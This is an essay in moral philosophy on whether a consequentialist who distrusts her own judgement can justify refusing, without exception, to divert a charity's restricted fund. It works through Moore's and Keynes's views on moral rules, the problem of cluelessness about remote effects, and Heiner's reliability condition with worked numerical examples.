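# Refusing Acts on Principle as a Consequentialist Who Distrusts Her Own Judgement

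## The question and the terms it needs

Consequentialism bases moral assessment, directly or through rules, on how good the consequences are. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which measures consequences by well-being and gives everyone's well-being the same weight. A common worry about consequentialism is that anyone who accepts it must be ready to lie, steal or do worse whenever they expect a better outcome from it. Many consequentialists reply that an agent should follow rules against some acts even when breaking them seems to promise a better outcome, because people who decide to make an exception are usually wrong. Consequentialists can give this reason without thinking the acts bad in themselves.

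A charity's treasurer looks after a restricted fund, money that donors gave for one stated purpose and that the charity has undertaken to spend on nothing else. She has become convinced that secretly moving the money to another programme would save lives. Compared with leaving the fund alone, moving it would save 10 more lives if she is right and 40 fewer if she is wrong, perhaps because the work the donors paid for collapses, or because the secret comes out and people stop donating. She is a consequentialist, so donors' wishes matter to her only because of the consequences of honouring them. Can she refuse outright to move the money if outcomes are all that matter?

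Refusing outright would mean adopting a fixed refusal, a policy of deciding beforehand not to do acts of a certain kind, even when doing one seems best. She may eventually meet a justified exception, a case in which breaking the rule would in fact have better consequences than keeping it, and under this policy she will still keep the rule. She might accept this because of self-distrust, which here means a belief, based on evidence, that her own judgements of a certain kind are often wrong or biased, rather than a general lack of confidence.

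### Actual and expected consequences

Act-consequentialism holds that an act is right only if no available alternative has better consequences. This leaves open whether what counts is the actual consequences or those to be expected when the agent chooses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and a freak accident kills the runaway on the way. Alice acted wrongly if actual consequences decide the matter, but not if expected consequences do. Some who accept that she acted wrongly add that she deserves no blame.

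The actual-consequences version also has odd results in the other direction. Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, imagines someone with a free afternoon and enough money for a cinema ticket. Lottery ticket 4711 is still on sale and will win a million dollars, which he could give to Oxfam. On this version, he ought to buy that ticket because he could ask for it, and going to the film is wrong, even though he cannot know which ticket to ask for. Bergström thinks such a norm cannot guide anyone, and he rejects the theory that produces it.

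An agent who has to choose before the results are in therefore needs something she can work with, and the usual candidate is expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives a small example, an act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. The treasurer can do the same sum. Suppose she is 90% confident that her diversion is a justified one:

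0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 9 − 4 = 5

Leaving the fund alone scores zero, so diverting it comes out ahead by five lives.

That answer depends on the 90% estimate. Hooker lists several things that might determine a probability, including what the agent believes, what people around her believe, and what the available evidence supports, whether or not anyone has recognised it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), only rational or justified estimates belong in the calculation. If the evidence supports 60%, the treasurer's sum becomes 6 − 16, an expected loss of ten lives instead of a gain of five, even though the fund and the people it might help are the same.

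### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

A standard of rightness is an account of what makes an act right or wrong, whether or not anyone can apply it when choosing. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose what to do. Critics had often attacked act-utilitarianism, the utilitarian form of act-consequentialism, by showing what goes wrong when people try to apply it to particular cases. Bales (1971) replied in *Act-utilitarianism* that these arguments fail because they do not distinguish the standard from the procedure.

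The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism gives an everyday example from investing. An investment's total return determines how good it is, but an investor may do better by putting her money in an index fund and leaving it there than by estimating the return on every stock and buying the highest. She still cares about returns as much as before, but she no longer trusts herself to pick the stocks.

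Utilitarians distinguished the standard of right action from the method of deciding what to do before the current terms for them existed. Jeremy Bentham proposed a calculus of pleasures and pains but did not expect anyone to work through it before every moral judgement. Henry Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the standard need not be the end at which people consciously aim.

Consequentialists disagree about whether rules belong only in the procedure or in the standard as well.

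| Position | Standard of rightness | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Act-consequentialism | An act is right only if no available alternative has better consequences (on some versions, better expected consequences). | The standard alone does not fix one. Calculating every choice is the obvious candidate, but hardly any consequentialist defends it. |
| Indirect consequentialism | The same as for act-consequentialism. | Rely on rules or dispositions, chosen because relying on them has the best results. |
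| Rule-consequentialism | An act is wrong if the rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences forbid it. | Follow those same rules. |

The word "indirect" is ambiguous. Eggleston (2014) points out in *Act utilitarianism* that some writers use it for theories such as rule-consequentialism, which judge an act by way of something else, and others use it for a kind of act utilitarianism that recommends making decisions by a procedure other than its own standard. The treasurer's position is of the second kind, because she keeps an act-consequentialist standard and wonders whether to decide by rule.

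Suppose she does and leaves the fund alone, but diverting it would have saved the ten. An indirect consequentialist who judges by actual consequences has to say that she chose the wrong act by the right method. A rule-consequentialist can say that she acted rightly, provided the best rules forbid such diversions. Hooker thinks that using expected rather than actual consequences makes the mismatch between method and act less frequent but does not eliminate it. Violations that nobody discovers often turn out well, but discovery is usually so damaging that even a small chance of it makes the expected consequences much worse.

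Rule-consequentialists look for one set of rules for everybody. Under act-consequentialism, each person should use the procedure that would work best for her, so two treasurers with different records of judgement might properly adopt different rules. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-consequentialism, act-consequentialists mostly ignore these individual differences and recommend the familiar prohibitions on stealing, lying and promise-breaking to all. The differences are harder to ignore for someone who has a rule because of her own rate of error.

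### Why not calculate every time?

People usually argue against calculating expected value at every choice on four grounds: missing information, the time and effort needed to get it, mistakes and bias, and loss of trust.

Hooker notes that an agent may not know all the alternatives open to her, what each might lead to, how good or bad those results would be, or how probable they are. The treasurer has rough probabilities and values, but her list of alternatives may be incomplete. She has been comparing secretly diverting the funds with doing nothing, and may never have considered asking the donors to lift the restriction.

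Even when the facts can be found, finding them can take more time and effort than they are worth. Hooker imagines choosing between two cheap bicycles for the ride to work. A buyer who spends months researching the choice, and meanwhile loses forty-five minutes every working day by walking, loses more than the difference between the bicycles is worth. This is a good argument for quick rules about small decisions, but it has less force for the treasurer, who has 10 lives on one side and 40 on the other and could reasonably spend weeks on the question.

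Trust raises a different problem because it concerns what other people expect. If everyone knew that everyone else would steal or break a promise whenever doing so seemed to have the best consequences, and that people tend to judge consequences in their own favour, they would have to spend much of their effort guarding against one another. Consequentialists disagree about how far this would go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-consequentialism lists D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and John Harsanyi among those who argue that trust would break down, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who argue that it would not.

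Secrecy weakens the argument from trust, and the treasurer plans to act in secret. The classic example comes from Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). A man dying on a desert island makes his companion promise to give his fortune to a jockey club. Once rescued, the companion sees that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it would not weaken people's general faith in promises. Smart held that it would be rational to give the money to the hospital, but admitted to being "pretty sure" of keeping the promise in practice. The treasurer's plan is much the same, except that a charity has accounts, colleagues and perhaps an auditor. She is also predicting that nobody will find out, and she could be wrong.

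This leaves mistakes and bias, which are the treasurer's real difficulty. She can gather more facts and take her time, but she will still be weighing the facts with the judgement she distrusts. Some errors are slips, which are more likely when the calculation is complicated or hurried. Others come from bias. In Smart's example, an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children. He will therefore probably come nearer the right answer if he relies on ordinary morality and does no utilitarian reasoning. Hooker adds that a bias towards oneself can distort estimates of both the probability and the size of harm to others.

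*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* points out that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country as a whole. They cannot all be right, and the essay treats this pattern as strong evidence that attempts at impartial calculation regularly go wrong. The evidence is suggestive, but some of the pattern may arise because people tend to know most about the policies that affect their own lives.

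The treasurer does not fit these examples exactly. The husband wants his divorce and the voter wants lower taxes or a better pension, whereas she would get no money for herself. If her judgement is biased, the bias must favour something else, such as a programme she admires or the picture of herself as the one who saw what had to be done. The standard examples do not show how large such an error would be, but they do give her a reason to check her own record before she relies on the 90% figure.

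### The charge of incoherence

Suppose she looks, does not like what she finds, and adopts the fixed refusal, so that she will never divert a restricted fund. If the rule always agrees with her best estimate of the consequences, it makes no difference to what she does. If it sometimes disagrees, following it then means choosing what she believes is the worse outcome. By her own first calculation, refusing loses five lives. Since her whole aim is good outcomes, she seems to be acting against it.

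Amending the rule does not obviously help. She could add exceptions for famines, epidemics and any other case where keeping the rule seems to do worse than breaking it. But the rule would then forbid diverting the fund except when diverting it is best, and to apply it she would have to estimate consequences case by case again.

Critics of rule-consequentialism regularly raised a closely related dilemma from the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s. They argued that the theory must either collapse into practical equivalence with act-consequentialism, by accumulating the same kind of exceptions, or be incoherent. Hooker answers the charge of incoherence by arguing that a rule-consequentialist need not start from an overriding commitment to maximise the good. The treasurer does start from that commitment, so as things stand she cannot use this defence.

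The most famous name for the second half of the dilemma is Smart's "superstitious rule-worship". He applied it to keeping a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases even when we know that breaking it will do better and have "perfect faith in the impartiality of our calculations". Such a rule is still an excellent rule of thumb for anyone short of time or impartiality. Smart compared it to a nautical almanac, the book of tables that spares sailors from working out astronomical positions at sea. If an almanac were right 99% of the time and a long direct calculation were right every time, it would be absurd for a navigator to do the calculation, find that it disagreed with the almanac, and steer by the almanac anyway.

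Smart allowed that sticking to the almanac may be sensible after all if the navigator is likely enough to make a mistake in the long calculation. The same holds for a utilitarian who keeps a conventional rule because bias has probably distorted her calculations. Half a century earlier, G. E. Moore had gone further than most in warning against departures from such rules. How much this helps the treasurer depends on how often she makes mistakes, and on whether knowing how often would let her correct her calculations and do without the rule.

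## Whether to trust a rule over one's own judgement

The classic argument for keeping to the rule comes from the Cambridge philosopher Moore, in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore was a consequentialist who thought that only an action's results can make it right. He nevertheless told people never to break certain rules, even when they could see some good in breaking them and none in keeping them.

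### Moore's argument

Moore begins with a concession. Nobody can show that lying, or even murder, has worse results than the alternatives in every single case, since circumstances vary and people know too little about causes. Some breaches of a good rule will therefore turn out for the best. He then asks whether anyone can be justified in assuming that her own case is one of these, and he answers that nobody can. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

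1. Keeping the rule is useful in a large majority of cases.
2. So in any particular case, breaking it is probably wrong.
3. People know little about what a particular act will lead to, or how good or bad the effects will be.
4. Someone who is wondering about an exception usually wants something that breaking the rule would bring, and this biases her.
5. So the rule is more likely to be useful in her case than she is to be right in thinking that it is not.
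6. So, although exceptions exist, she can never know which they are, and she should never break the rule.

In the fourth step, Moore expects bias "if the question arises at all", because people seldom look for exceptions to a rule that doesn't stop them from doing what they want. A treasurer with no special interest in the other programme would probably never have asked how the restricted fund could help it. The fact that she is asking is some evidence, though not much, that she wants a particular answer.

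Moore defends the first step earlier in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, but only in outline. He argues that if murder were common, people would be so insecure that they would spend time protecting themselves that they could put to better use. Legal protection of property lets them put their energy to good use, and promises help them work together. These benefits depend on the desires to go on living and to own property, which Moore thinks are present in every known society. He also thinks that people who disagree about what is good in itself could accept the same rules, because on almost any view good things can exist only in a civilised society. He is less sure of other rules. The usual defence of chastity, for example, assumes conjugal jealousy and paternal affection, and Moore finds it easy to imagine a civilised society without them.

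Moore adds an argument that would apply even to someone who could pick out the exceptions. When other people hear that she broke the rule, they will notice what her act has in common with ordinary wrongdoing and overlook the unusual facts that justified it, so a right act will mostly encourage wrong ones. It will also affect the agent herself, because having once approved of a generally wrong act, she will find it easier to approve of an unjustified one. Moore concludes that society does well to punish a breach of a useful rule even when the breach was right.

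Sidgwick allowed that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong exception right, but secrecy only avoids setting an example to others. A treasurer who has secretly diverted one restricted fund may still find it easier to do again, because she knows how and remembers that nothing happened. The effects of example and habit are consequences she has to count, and if they are bad enough, the diversion was never justified. The argument from ignorance and bias is different because it concerns whether she can weigh the consequences correctly.

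Moore's position is more limited than his "never" suggests. He recommends unconditional obedience only to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. Where certain kinds of theft are normal, he says, it is doubtful whether one person does any good by abstaining. He sees a strong probability in favour of following even a bad custom, but he will not say that this always outweighs the individual's own judgement, and the example set by breaking a bad custom may do good. He thinks nearly everything people do falls outside the short list of useful and established rules, and there the individual should judge the likely good and bad effects directly.

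The treasurer's rule seems to be on the short list. It combines a promise with a restriction on the use of property, charities mostly observe it, and treasurers who break it face penalties. Moore counts the penalties too, because a punishment is one of the effects of an act and often a worse evil than the act would otherwise have caused.

### What a high base rate can show

The first two steps give a base rate, the proportion of cases in which something holds before anyone looks at the details. Most fire alarms in office buildings are false, but someone who hears one and sees flames in the corridor should still leave. If she only smells something that might be toast, the base rate should count for much more. She needs to know how much more often such evidence turns up in real fires than in false alarms. A high base rate supports the rule only when the agent's evidence about her own case is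 too weak to outweigh it.

Moore's fifth step obscures this condition. He compares the probability that the rule is useful in a case with the probability that the agent is right in thinking it is not. If both probabilities are based on everything she knows, including that she has reached this verdict, they must add up to one, because either she is right about the exception or the rule is useful after all. The step then amounts to the claim that people who think they have found an exception are wrong more often than right. That may well be true, but it does not follow from the fact that the rule is useful in most cases. If the first probability is instead only the general rate at which the rule is useful, the comparison leaves out whatever she has learned about this case.

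The argument therefore depends mostly on the third and fourth steps, which are claims about evidence. The treasurer has some figures, a strong conviction and a sense of urgency. People about to make a disastrous diversion would probably have all of these too, so they do little to distinguish the two kinds of case. Written permission from every donor would be very different evidence, but then she would have no restriction to break and no need for secrecy.

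Moore gives good reasons to think that such evidence is usually weak, but he does not show that it is always weak, or equally weak for everybody, so his argument supports only a strong presumption against breaking the rule. His claim that we can never know which cases are exceptions does not justify anything stronger, because by his own account nobody ever knows that any action is her duty. To know that, she would have to compare its effects with those of every alternative throughout an infinite future. People therefore have to act on probabilities, and someone who could reliably recognise a probable exception would have enough reason to break the rule.

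One could defend the stricter conclusion even if the agent could act safely on strong evidence. The desire that distorts her estimate may also distort her view of how strong the evidence is. A rule with the exception "unless the evidence is very good" would then permit many of the acts it was meant to prevent. Moore does not make this argument, though it seems to be in the spirit of his remark about bias, and it depends on a claim about people that he asserts in his chapter without testing.

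The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes Moore's position as a very conservative form of two-level consequentialism, because he wants people to keep the rules despite apparently compelling evidence that breaking one would do more good. The word "apparently" matters because Moore never says that breaking a rule would still be wrong if the evidence were as good as it looks.

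### Keynes's objection

John Maynard Keynes, the future economist, was a twenty-year-old mathematics student when he attacked Moore's argument in January 1904, three months after *Principia Ethica* came out. He read a paper with the same title as Moore's chapter to the Apostles, an exclusive Cambridge discussion society to which Moore also belonged.

Moore argued that nobody can call one action even probably better than another without assuming that its remote effects will not generally reverse the balance of its near ones. He called this assumption a "large postulate" and thought that nobody had yet justified it. Keynes, in *The Collected Works of John Maynard Keynes*, replies that the assumption is unnecessary. If there is evidence that an act will do more good than harm over the next year, and no reason at all to expect either good or harm from it afterwards, then the evidence on balance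 still favours the act, and anyone may say that it is "probably right".

This is a version of the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probabilities when there is no reason to prefer one to another. Suppose the near effects of an act are better than those of the alternative by five lives, the treasurer's first estimate. Suppose also that the remote effects are equally likely to favour either, and that the difference between them follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the centre) of 1,000 lives. The act then has about a 50.2% chance of turning out better in total, so Keynes's "probably right" is only just true. The expected advantage is still the full five lives, because the remote gains and losses cancel on average.

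According to Robert Skidelsky's editorial note to the paper, Keynes read Moore as identifying probability with frequency, the proportion of times something happens out of the times it might. Nobody has such frequencies for the long-run effects of actions, so on this reading Moore fell back on the accepted rules because he had no probabilities. *Keynes and the Ethics of Socialism* (2019) goes further and says that the frequency theory forced him to that conclusion, since it cannot be applied to single events.

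Moore's text does not fit this reading well. When he argues in section 99 for never breaking a useful rule, he refers to the probability that breaking it would be wrong "in any particular case". His problem about the far future comes six sections earlier and applies to rules as much as to acts, because a rule's good effects in the next few years could also reverse later. He asks for the same postulate in both cases and only then argues that rules are the safer guide. If Keynes's principle works, it removes a difficulty that Moore shared with everyone, but people still have to recognise exceptions with poor information and a strong wish to find them.

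The principle of indifference is also less secure than Keynes thought at twenty. Backhouse and Bateman (2006), in *A cunning purchase*, say that his ideas about uncertainty arose as part of his critique of Moore's ethics, and Donald Gillies traces those ideas to the 1930s in a later chapter of the same volume. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) Keynes still called the principle necessary, but by 1936 he was writing that equal probabilities based on ignorance lead "to absurdities". One familiar problem is that the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the treasurer lists "good remote effects" and "bad remote effects", each gets a probability of a half. If she then divides the bad effects into those that come through the donors and those that come through the staff, the probability of good effects falls to a third, although she has learned nothing.

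Keynes's *Treatise*, reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes* (1978), contains a better objection to Moore, which is that it may be rational to act on the less probable of two hypotheses if doing so leads to the greater good. Moore's fifth step compares probabilities but leaves out the stakes. An agent who is probably wrong might still have reason to break a rule if being right would save thousands and being wrong would do very little harm. Moore could hardly disagree, because in his next section he weighs the size of a good against the chance of getting it. In the treasurer's case, the stakes favour keeping the rule. Her mistakes lose four times what her successes gain, so even a verdict that is right more often than not may be too unreliable to act on.

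Keynes did not conclude from this that people should calculate boldly. According to Zappia, the *Treatise* rejects maximising expected utility where probabilities are not numerically precise, and that would cast doubt on both the treasurer's 90% and Moore's majority of cases. In a prize essay on Edmund Burke, also written in 1904, Keynes argued that people predict so badly that it is seldom wise to give up a present benefit for a doubtful future one. This is itself a general rule based on human ignorance, and the young Keynes evidently had no objection to it as long as nobody had to obey it every time.

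### Whether Moore changed his mind

Bateman, in *G. E. Moore and J. M. Keynes*, argues that Keynes played a leading part in changing Moore's mind about moral rules. On this account, Moore was a rule utilitarian in 1903, holding that right conduct requires obedience to certain rules. By the time of *Ethics* (1912), he had become an act utilitarian who thought that individuals are always justified in judging a case for themselves and have no obligation to follow general rules.

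In 1903 Moore told people always to obey certain rules, but he did not say that the rules make acts right. In the same chapter he defines duty as the action that "will cause more good to exist in the Universe" than any possible alternative, and he says that neglecting an established rule will sometimes be the best course. Someone who keeps a useful rule in one of those cases follows his advice but, by his definition, fails to do her duty. His position is therefore indirect consequentialism with an unusually strict decision procedure.

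The fifth chapter of *Ethics* keeps the same standard of rightness. Moore answers people who hold that some rules bind whatever the consequences by saying that it must always be wrong to knowingly make the world worse on the whole. He says ordinary moral rules are general rules with very few exceptions. This is close to what he had said nine years earlier, except that the chapter does not repeat his advice never to act on an exception. Bateman is right that the emphasis has moved, and someone who read only the later chapter would not guess how strict the earlier one had been.

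Permission for individuals to judge every case for themselves is harder to find in Moore. He comes closest in a passage about choosing in advance. If a man has every reason to think that one course will have the best results, Moore says, people would be justified in telling him that he ought to take it, even though it may turn out that he ought not. Whether this frees him from rules depends on what counts as a reason to think a course will have the best results. A rule's general record counts, and so does the fact that he badly wants to break it. If he gives these their proper weight, he may end up following the rule, as *Principia Ethica* says he should.

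Moore did become clearer about actual results. Broad (1914) reported that the theory in *Ethics* made rightness depend entirely on them, which seemed paradoxical at first sight. He also reported that it relied heavily on the idea of justified praise and blame. Moore accepted the paradox. On this view, a treasurer who diverted the fund against all the evidence, and by luck saved ten lives, would have acted rightly but might still deserve the strongest condemnation. Broad thought that the theory had to bring in probability somewhere, and it does so in deciding how to choose and whom to blame. Keynes may well have pushed Moore to separate these questions, but the chapter does not mention him and would read naturally as a clarification of the earlier book.

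### Keynes looks back

Keynes returned to the quarrel in September 1938 in "My Early Beliefs", a memoir for his friends that *Keynes and the Ethics of Socialism* quotes at length. He says that Moore's section on the justification of rules was an important reason he spent his leisure for many years on the theory of probability. He and his friends had accepted Moore's view of what is good but rejected the part about obeying rules. They claimed that they were entitled to decide each case for themselves, and that they had enough "wisdom, experience and self-control" to do it well.

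By 1938 Keynes no longer believed the second claim. According to the website Wittgenstein's Logic of Language, he meant his memoir *My Early Beliefs* partly as a warning to young Marxists. In it he called his circle's view of human nature "disastrously mistaken", because they had supposed that people were far more reasonable than they are. He compared himself and his friends to water-spiders, skimming over a stream without touching the currents underneath. He had also come to see civilisation as a "precarious crust", in John Toye's words (quoted in Emmett 2017), built up by a very few people. Keynes thought that rules and conventions held it together, and that the young men who laughed at those rules had not noticed this.

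Keynes still rejected Moore's view. "I remain, and always will remain, an immoralist," he wrote, meaning someone who recognises no obligation to conform, and Mitchell, in *The Ethics of Keynes*, judges that he distanced himself "only somewhat" from his early views. In 1938 he seems to have thought that nobody is obliged to obey a rule as such, but that he and his friends had been foolish to trust themselves so far without one. A consequentialist can consistently hold both opinions, and the treasurer is considering roughly this position.

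The memoir is weak evidence about human judgement. It is one man's recollection, more than thirty years later, of a small group of clever students, and he was telling it to make a point. Leonard Woolf, who had been one of them, denied Keynes's claim that they had ignored Moore's concern with good results for everyone. Keynes also gives no count of the cases that they judged on the merits and got wrong. His change of mind still carries some weight because it moved him towards Moore's conclusion, which he had built a theory of probability partly to escape. He later conceded the premise about people, which that theory had never addressed.

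### When nobody can see the remote effects

The problem of the far future has since returned in a more severe form. Moore hoped that the effects of an action fade until, after a century, it makes no difference which action one chose. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, explains why many philosophers now think that they spread and grow. A trivial act can slightly delay a child's conception, so that a different sperm reaches the egg and a different person is born. That person has different children and affects the lives of everyone they meet. In one of Hájek's examples, arriving at the pub a millisecond later might replace a line of moral saints with a line of monsters.

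James Lenman turned this into an objection to consequentialism in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in southern Germany in 100 BC who has massacred a village and, on a whim, spares the last survivor, a pregnant woman. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, which the bandit could not have foreseen. Lenman argues that a great many ordinary acts change who will exist, so their unforeseeable effects are vastly larger than their foreseeable ones. A theory that judges acts by all their effects therefore gives no real guidance, because nobody has more than the faintest idea which acts are right by its standard.

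Moving to rules does not avoid this problem. A general practice of honouring restricted funds affects which charities grow, whom they employ and whom they help, so it changes who is born, just as a single diversion would. The sums involved are, if anything, larger. If ignorance of remote effects prevents us from saying whether this diversion would be for the best, it should also prevent us from saying whether the rule against diversions is. Moore's first premise, that the rule is useful in most cases, then has no more support than the treasurer's belief that her case is an exception.

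Keynes's 1904 reply is still the obvious one. If we have no reason to expect an act's remote effects to be good rather than bad, they cancel in expectation, and we can judge the act by its near effects. Lenman doubted the principle of indifference that this reply relies on, and he thought that even if it worked, it would leave consequentialists with absurdly weak reasons. He compared them to a commander choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings who knows only that one of them will break a dog's leg. The dog's injury gives the commander some reason to prefer the other plan, but it hardly seems a good basis for choosing.

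Hilary Greaves answers in *Cluelessness* (2016) by dividing the problem. In simple cases the ignorance is symmetrical. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it is just as credible that not helping her would. Greaves thinks a principle of indifference limited to such cases is hard to deny, even though the unlimited version leads to paradoxes. An agent who goes by expected value can then ignore the remote effects, so the bandit was right to expect his mercy to do good, even though it led to disaster.

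Other cases are complex, because there are real reasons to expect large remote effects in each direction and no evident way to weigh them. Greaves discusses charity, where saving lives in a poor country may change the size of its population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Such arguments do not cancel out merely because we cannot settle them. The treasurer's plan is partly of this kind, since lives saved now and trust lost now could each have systematic effects for decades. Following the rule could also have such effects, so she cannot assume that it is the safe choice.

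Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) gives more support to following rules. She argues on statistical grounds that Lenman is too pessimistic. In her view, people can have good evidence that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and they can adopt strategies based on those patterns even when they can't know the full results of any single act. On the earlier figures, one act with an expected advantage of five lives, and remote effects that typically swing the total by 1,000 either way, has a 50.2% chance of turning out better. If 40,000 people act on the same pattern and the remote effects are independent, the expected gain is 200,000 lives and the typical swing is also 200,000, because independent swings partly cancel. The chance that the pattern does good overall rises to about 84%, and with 160,000 such acts it is about 98%.

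Those numbers hold only if the remote effects average out at zero. If a practice has a systematic bad effect a century later, repeating it 160,000 times makes the damage more certain. Judging each case carefully and doing what seems best is also a pattern of action, and its average results could in principle be better than the rule's. The statistical reply therefore makes it possible to compare policies again, but the comparison still has to rest on evidence people can get, about effects that happen soon enough for someone to observe them.

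### What an established rule adds

On that evidence, an established rule can have several advantages over the treasurer's own judgement. If people have followed and broken it many times and noticed what happened, it reflects more cases than she will meet in her career. They were also not thinking about her favourite programme when they settled on it, so any biases in the rule are unlikely to match hers exactly. And if Moore is right that people with very different ideas of the good can accept the same basic rules, she is partly protected against mistakes about what matters as well as about what will happen.

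A rule is also useful partly because people already follow it. Donors give to restricted funds because charities generally keep to the restrictions, and other people make plans that depend on the money staying where it is. The treasurer may know less about those plans than the people who made them. This is partly why Moore insisted that a rule be generally practised before anyone treats it as binding. A rule she invented last week, however wise, would have no track record, and nobody would be relying on it.

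An old and respected rule may never have been tested. Moore thought moral feeling had probably attached originally to many entirely useless religious rites. Rules can last because they suit powerful people, or because nobody can see what would happen without them. They can also outlive the conditions that made them useful, which was Moore's worry about chastity. A consequentialist who relies on convention needs some reason to think that bad results would have weakened it, by making people complain, leave or try something else.

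There is some reason to trust the rule against diverting restricted funds. Donors can take their money to another charity, auditors look for misuse, and scandals teach others what to avoid. But secret diversions mostly become known when they go wrong, so anyone who judges by the public cases will tend to overestimate how often they do harm. There may also be diversions that damaged the original programme without anyone finding out why it declined, and missing these leads to the opposite error. The treasurer can conclude that the rule is better supported than her own conviction, which counts for little when so many mistaken people have felt the same. She still does not know how often someone in her position, with evidence like hers, has been right.

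## Calculating when a fixed refusal does better than case-by-case judgement

The accuracy the treasurer needs depends on the stakes. If diverting a restricted fund saves 10 lives when she is right and loses 40 when she is wrong, she needs four successes to offset each mistake, so she breaks even if her verdicts in favour of diverting are right 80% of the time. If they are right less often, she does better by never diverting a restricted fund.

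She probably cannot observe that percentage directly, because few treasurers divert enough funds to have a record. The economist Ronald Heiner found a way to calculate it from quantities that are easier to think about separately. *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (Heiner 1983) is about economics rather than ethics, and tries to explain why people behave regularly enough for economists to predict them. Heiner argued that people who respond unreliably to their circumstances do better with a short list of permitted actions than with a long one.

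Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, illustrates the idea with a game. Another player moves first and picks one of three actions. The agent gets 3 for matching that action and nothing for a mismatch, but she has a fourth action that pays 2 whatever the other player did. If she matches correctly nine times in ten, she averages 2.7 and should keep trying to match. If she matches correctly only half the time, she averages 1.5 and should take the fourth action every time, even though the matching action would always pay more.

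### Heiner's reliability condition

Heiner asks whether an agent should keep a particular act on her list or rule it out completely. The answer depends on five quantities:

- p, the share of cases in which the act is right (Heiner writes π);
- r, the chance that she does it when it is right;
- w, the chance that she does it when it is wrong;
- g, the gain from doing it when it is right;
- l, the loss from doing it when it is wrong.

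Compare an agent who may do the act with one who has ruled it out. In a share p × r of all cases, the act is right and the first agent does it, so she gains g. In a share (1 − p) × w, it is wrong and she does it anyway, so she loses l. In every other case she doesn't do it, and the two agents end up in the same position. Keeping the act on the list therefore pays only if

p × r × g − (1 − p) × w × l > 0

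which rearranges to

r/w > (l/g) × (1 − p)/p

Heiner called the left side the reliability ratio, which is how many times more likely she is to do the act when it is right than when it is wrong. The right side is the tolerance limit, the ratio above which allowing the act does more good than harm. The limit rises when mistakes do more harm relative to the good that successes do, and when the act is right less often.

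A review of Heiner's work, Araki (1990), in *Reliability of Decision Making*, derives the same condition and defines g and l as differences between doing the act and not doing it. The comparison therefore includes the people whom refusal fails to save. If the treasurer refuses a justified diversion, ten people die who would have lived, and g already includes those ten lives.

Under this condition, an agent will often do best to rule out an act that would sometimes have helped. Heiner treats such exclusions as normal in a good repertoire.

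### The treasurer's figures

Suppose diverting a restricted fund would be right in 5% of the cases that treasurers like her consider. She recognises 90% of those, but she also decides to divert in 20% of the cases where it would be wrong. These numbers are invented, and her judgement in this example is fairly good, since she gets most cases of both kinds right.

In 1,000 cases, 50 diversions would be justified and 950 would not. She carries out 45 of the justified ones and gains 450 lives. She also carries out 190 of the others and loses 7,600. She is therefore right in only 45 of the 235 cases where she decides to divert, or about 19%, even though she recognises nine in ten of the justified cases. Unjustified cases are so much more common that misjudging one in five of them accounts for most of her diversions.

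If she refused every time, she would give up the 450 lives but avoid losing the 7,600, a net saving of 7,150. Heiner's condition also favours refusal, because her reliability ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, is below the tolerance limit of (40/10) × (0.95/0.05), or 76.

To close that gap, she would have to cut her mistaken diversions from 20% of the unjustified cases to about 1.2%, or from 190 to 11. Getting better at finding justified cases would not be enough, because her ratio would rise only to 5 even if she recognised every one. She might also have the base rate wrong. With the same error rates, judging each case would do better than a fixed refusal if more than about 47% of the cases were justified. She therefore needs some reason to think the true figure is well below a half, but she does not need to know whether it is 5% or 15%.

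She also has to measure the quantities over the same set of cases. If she counts every restricted fund she has ever administered, p may be tiny, but w will be too, because she never thought of diverting most of them. If she counts only the cases where she felt strongly tempted, both will be higher. Either set can work, but taking p from one and w from the other gives a meaningless result.

More information would help less than she might expect. Araki distinguishes how reliable an agent's information is from how reliably she acts on it. Suppose an adviser sends her a favourable report in 95% of justified cases and 5% of unjustified ones, a ratio of 19. She acts on 90% of favourable reports, but she also finds a reason to divert after 20% of unfavourable ones. She will then divert in 86.5% of justified cases and 23.5% of unjustified ones, a ratio of about 3.7. If she keeps responding to reports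 this way, even an infallible adviser would raise her ratio only to 4.5, far below 76.

### Raising the stakes

These figures support refusing when the possible gain is 10 lives. Now suppose the possible gain is larger, but a mistake still loses 40 lives and the treasurer's error rates stay the same.

| Lives gained if she is right | How often "divert" must be right to break even | Result of 1,000 cases at her fixed error rates |
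|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 7,150 lives lost |
| 100 | 29% | 3,100 lives lost |
| 169 | 19% | roughly even |
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 37,400 lives gained |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 442,400 lives gained |

The break-even gain is 7,600 divided by 45, or about 169 lives per success. Above that, her 45 successes save more lives than her 190 mistakes lose, so she should divert the fund even though she is wrong four times out of five. A constant error rate therefore cannot justify an absolute refusal, because as long as she is sometimes right, some gain is large enough to justify acting.

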